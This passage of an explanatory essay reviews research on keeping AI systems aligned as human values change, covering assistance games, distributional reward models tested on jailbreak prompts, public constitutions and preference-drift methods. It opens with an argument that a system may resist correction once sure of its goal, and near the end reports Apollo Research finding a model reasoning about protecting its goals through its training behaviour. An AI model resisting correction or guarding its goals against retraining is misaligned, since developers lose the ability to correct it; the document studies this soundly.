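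The system's resistance to correction is dangerous if its assumptions lead it to a wrong goal however much evidence it collects. It would do little harm if the system would arrive at the right goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) presents this argument as a reply by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI may ask people about the colour because it is uncertain which they prefer, but it has no doubts about making paperclips.

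According to Arbital, if anyone could write down starting assumptions that reliably led to the right goal, the main problem would be solved and deference would hardly matter. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that this would be hard, because the assumptions have to settle what behaviour leaves open. Uncertainty about the goal can therefore give people time to correct a system, but that time runs out as the system becomes sure of the goal.

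### Tests of uncertain systems

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. It treats the written function as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the situations she had in mind. If she designs a robot for a place with grass and dirt paths and never thinks about lava, an ordinary robot that later meets lava may walk straight across it. She would have written the same function however strongly she felt about lava, so the paper's robot is designed to allow for the possibility that lava might be very bad. In simulations on small grids, a robot that planned cautiously under this uncertainty went round the lava. The method addresses new situations directly, but a robot this cautious may also avoid new things that are harmless.

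Caution can also make a system less deferential. Neth notes that a system that gives extra weight to the worst case may choose not to ask, because an answer might mislead it.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) tested an assistance game on a larger scale. An assistant helped people build structures in a *Minecraft*-based environment without knowing in advance what they wanted to build. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed compared with building alone. The assistant also did much better than one trained with PPO. This is good evidence that a system can be useful while it is still working out what someone wants. Because the study only measured help with a building task, it gives little evidence about whether such an assistant would accept being switched off or notice if a player's preferences changed over several years.

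### Recording disagreement

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the method alongside their proof about the Borda count. In one version, the range is a bell curve with a mean and a spread. In another, the model assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons, without any record of who made them or what standard the raters applied.

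The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's early data, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. These standards conflict when a user tries a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Suppose the harmful answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores about 0 on both. A model that uses averages would choose the harmful answer, which averages 0.5. The researchers instead used a cautious rule that compares the score each answer falls below only 1% of the time. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.5 − 2.33 × 3.5 = −7.7 for the harmful answer. A refusal with a standard deviation of 1 gets −2.3, so the rule chooses the refusal.

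The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts on which each reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. It also gives each model's accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
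| One score, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, with the cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range of scores by itself made the model slightly worse. When the researchers added the cautious rule, the model failed about half as often as the ordinary model but was two points less accurate. The bell-curve version improved less, to a failure rate of 20.3%. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot against these reward models, so they did not find out whether it would exploit errors in the ranges as chatbots exploit errors in single scores.

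The method did detect disagreement. When the researchers trained the version with evenly spaced scores on helpfulness alone, the prompt and answer explained 63% of the variation in scores. The figure was 53% for harmlessness alone and 41% for the two combined. A developer who saw a similar drop after adding new comparisons would know that something had changed, but not whether people had changed their minds or different people had judged the answers.

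Being cautious is also a value judgement. The cautious rule protects a minority from answers it strongly dislikes, but ignores how much a minority might gain from an answer. In the earlier example of the college chatbot, the rule would leave out the Pell Grant, as ordinary training does, because mentioning the grant mildly annoys most users and omitting it counts as harmless.

### Models for groups and individuals

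A developer can also stop combining everyone's judgements. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn several reward functions for a society at once. Their method assumes that people mostly agree on what a value such as safety means in practice, and differ in how much it matters to them. It asks people which of two courses of action they prefer overall, and also which better serves each separate value. It then learns one shared score per value and sorts people into groups, each with its own weights:

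score for a group = sum of (the group's weight for a value × the action's score on that value)

Suppose a fast route scores 10 for speed and 2 for safety, and a slow one scores 4 and 9. If a group gives speed a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, the fast route totals 8.4 and the slow one 5, so the group prefers the fast route. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the totals are 4.4 and 7.5, and a group with those weights prefers the slow route. If someone later came to care more about safety, a developer could in principle change that person's weights without relearning what safety means. Asking about each value separately also gives some of the reasons for a preference that an ordinary comparison leaves out.

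Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two artificial environments. It needs more data to place a new person than some rival methods. The assumption that people mean the same thing by a value is plausible for road safety, but much less so for a value such as respect, where people may disagree about what counts as respectful.

A model for each person goes further, but it can narrow what that person sees. An assistant fitted to her past choices offers her more of the same, so she then chooses from a smaller selection. Her new choices seem to confirm the model because she had few chances to contradict it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran cite research in which recommender systems narrowed what users encountered and chose without making them more satisfied overall. Tomašev and colleagues model a version of this problem, the trust trap, in which user and assistant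 together fall behind changes in the world. Evidence from real platforms is mixed, as the experiments with YouTube showed. A personal assistant could counter the narrowing by occasionally offering things its model predicts the user will not choose, which would also give it better data.

### Wider public input

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. They asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on each other's, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with one Anthropic wrote itself. They then trained one model on each constitution.

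The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. It was about as good as the other model at language and mathematics, and about as helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The experiment shows that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. But lower bias doesn't necessarily mean that the model better matches the participants' values, and looking for broad agreement leaves out the questions on which people are most divided.

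OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in some of the places where they did not. The study did not measure how the changes affected a model or its users.

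Both projects consulted a wider range of people but recorded their views at only one point in time, so they would need to be repeated to deal with preference drift. Public consultation is at least easy to repeat, and each new round would show which rules had lost support.

### Giving more weight to recent choices

The simplest way to keep a model current is to count recent choices more heavily, as the running estimate in Tomašev and colleagues' model does. With a learning rate of 0.1, the latest answer has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and so on. With a higher rate, the estimate adjusts faster when a person changes.

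Giving more weight to recent answers makes the estimate noisier. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is about as reliable as an equal average of 19 answers, and at 0.5, an average of only 3. If someone wavers evenly between two options, the estimate of how often she picks one of them will typically be off by 11 percentage points at the lower rate and 29 at the higher. A developer with thousands of raters can average out the noise and still favour recent answers. An assistant with one user often can't, and may mistake a bad week for a lasting change in the user's values.

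Asking people again deals with the shortage of recent data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have their algorithm request new comparisons as it learns, because a model fitted in a single round may generalise badly in use. But repeated questions may also change people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people who make a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. A company that surveyed the same people every month might therefore help to entrench the opinions it meant to track. Kanwal and Tran also cite work showing that answers depend on whether people choose, rate or price the options.

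Testing whether such methods keep up with moral change as it happens could take a century, so Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* from historical texts. They trained language models on writing from each century from the 13th to the 21st, and used these models in place of people from those times. In the benchmark's three kinds of task, an alignment method has to follow values as they change from century to century, predict the next change, or cope with values that it influences itself. Some of the methods they tested only kept up with the latest values, while others extrapolated from past trends.

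ProgressGym lets researchers compare methods over much longer periods than any experiment on people could cover. But nine centuries give only eight century-to-century changes to learn from, and the surviving texts over-represent people who could read and write. Even if a method predicted the next change correctly, that wouldn't show whether the change was good. Extending a trend can also fail in the short run, as the reversal in American support for the death penalty shows.

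All forms of updating assume that the system lets its developers change it. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, reports in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. It could also preserve outdated goals, if a model kept protecting what its developers used to want. The report is not evidence that retraining failed, but it does mean that developers should check whether a retrained model has adopted the new values or only acts on them during training.

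### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. The people it affects would negotiate those standards. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road even when its passenger wants it to break them. An assistant should help its user while respecting other people's interests, and should let the user's values develop without manipulating or restricting them.

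They argue that developers already do something like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful rather than say what they want for themselves. On this view a narrow sample of raters matters less, because raters only have to understand the standard, not share every user's values. But people can interpret the same standard differently, as the frequent disagreements between Anthropic's raters and researchers showed.

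Negotiation also allows rules other than adding up preferences. For instance, the agreed standard could let copyright holders veto a chatbot that copies published stories, even if most users would enjoy it. For judgements about harm, the people most at risk could have the most say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that agreeing on a limited set of rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

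People may not agree on which norms a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that if a system has little effect on others, each side can use its own system. In other cases, developers could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. But someone would have to predict those norms from what people have said and done, which brings back the original difficulty. Agreed norms can also become outdated, and those who benefit from them may block a revision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems that adapt as norms evolve, but they offer an argument and a research programme, and have not built or tested such a system.

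### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. The system would have to limit inner conflict, limit its influence on her, avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences, keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, and have her approval at the end.

The method measures influence by comparing a person's expected preferences with those she would have under a baseline, such as having no system or, in education, having a human tutor. It limits this gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. These limits apply to lock-in as well as manipulation, because the gap grows both when the system talks her into something new and when it prevents a change of mind she would have had without it.

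Because the gaps are summed over time, a lasting change counts again at every later step. If an assistant gets someone interested in gardening, for example, a gap of 0.1 that lasts 100 weeks uses as much of the allowance as a gap of 1 that lasts 10 weeks. Over a long enough period, even a small and welcome change would exceed any fixed limit, unless the baseline also led to gardening.

Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how strict the limits should be. They concede that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway is a poor guide when that development is harmful, as with addiction.

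### Constitutions that developers can revise

Written constitutions are the one alternative to fitted preferences that companies already use widely. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, revises the answers and learns from the revisions. The company can change the model's values by editing the text and training again, without first collecting thousands of new human judgements. Outsiders can also read a published constitution and object to particular passages, which they can't do with a reward model's scores.

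The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are evidence that training on such documents can improve behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data, but they did not test whether learned values can be revised. A direct test would change one principle, retrain the model, and check in many settings whether the old principle still had any effect. It might, because Christian and colleagues found that traces of the base model remained in reward models after hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

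Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times. These documents do change in practice, but each company decides when to revise its own and whose objections to accept.
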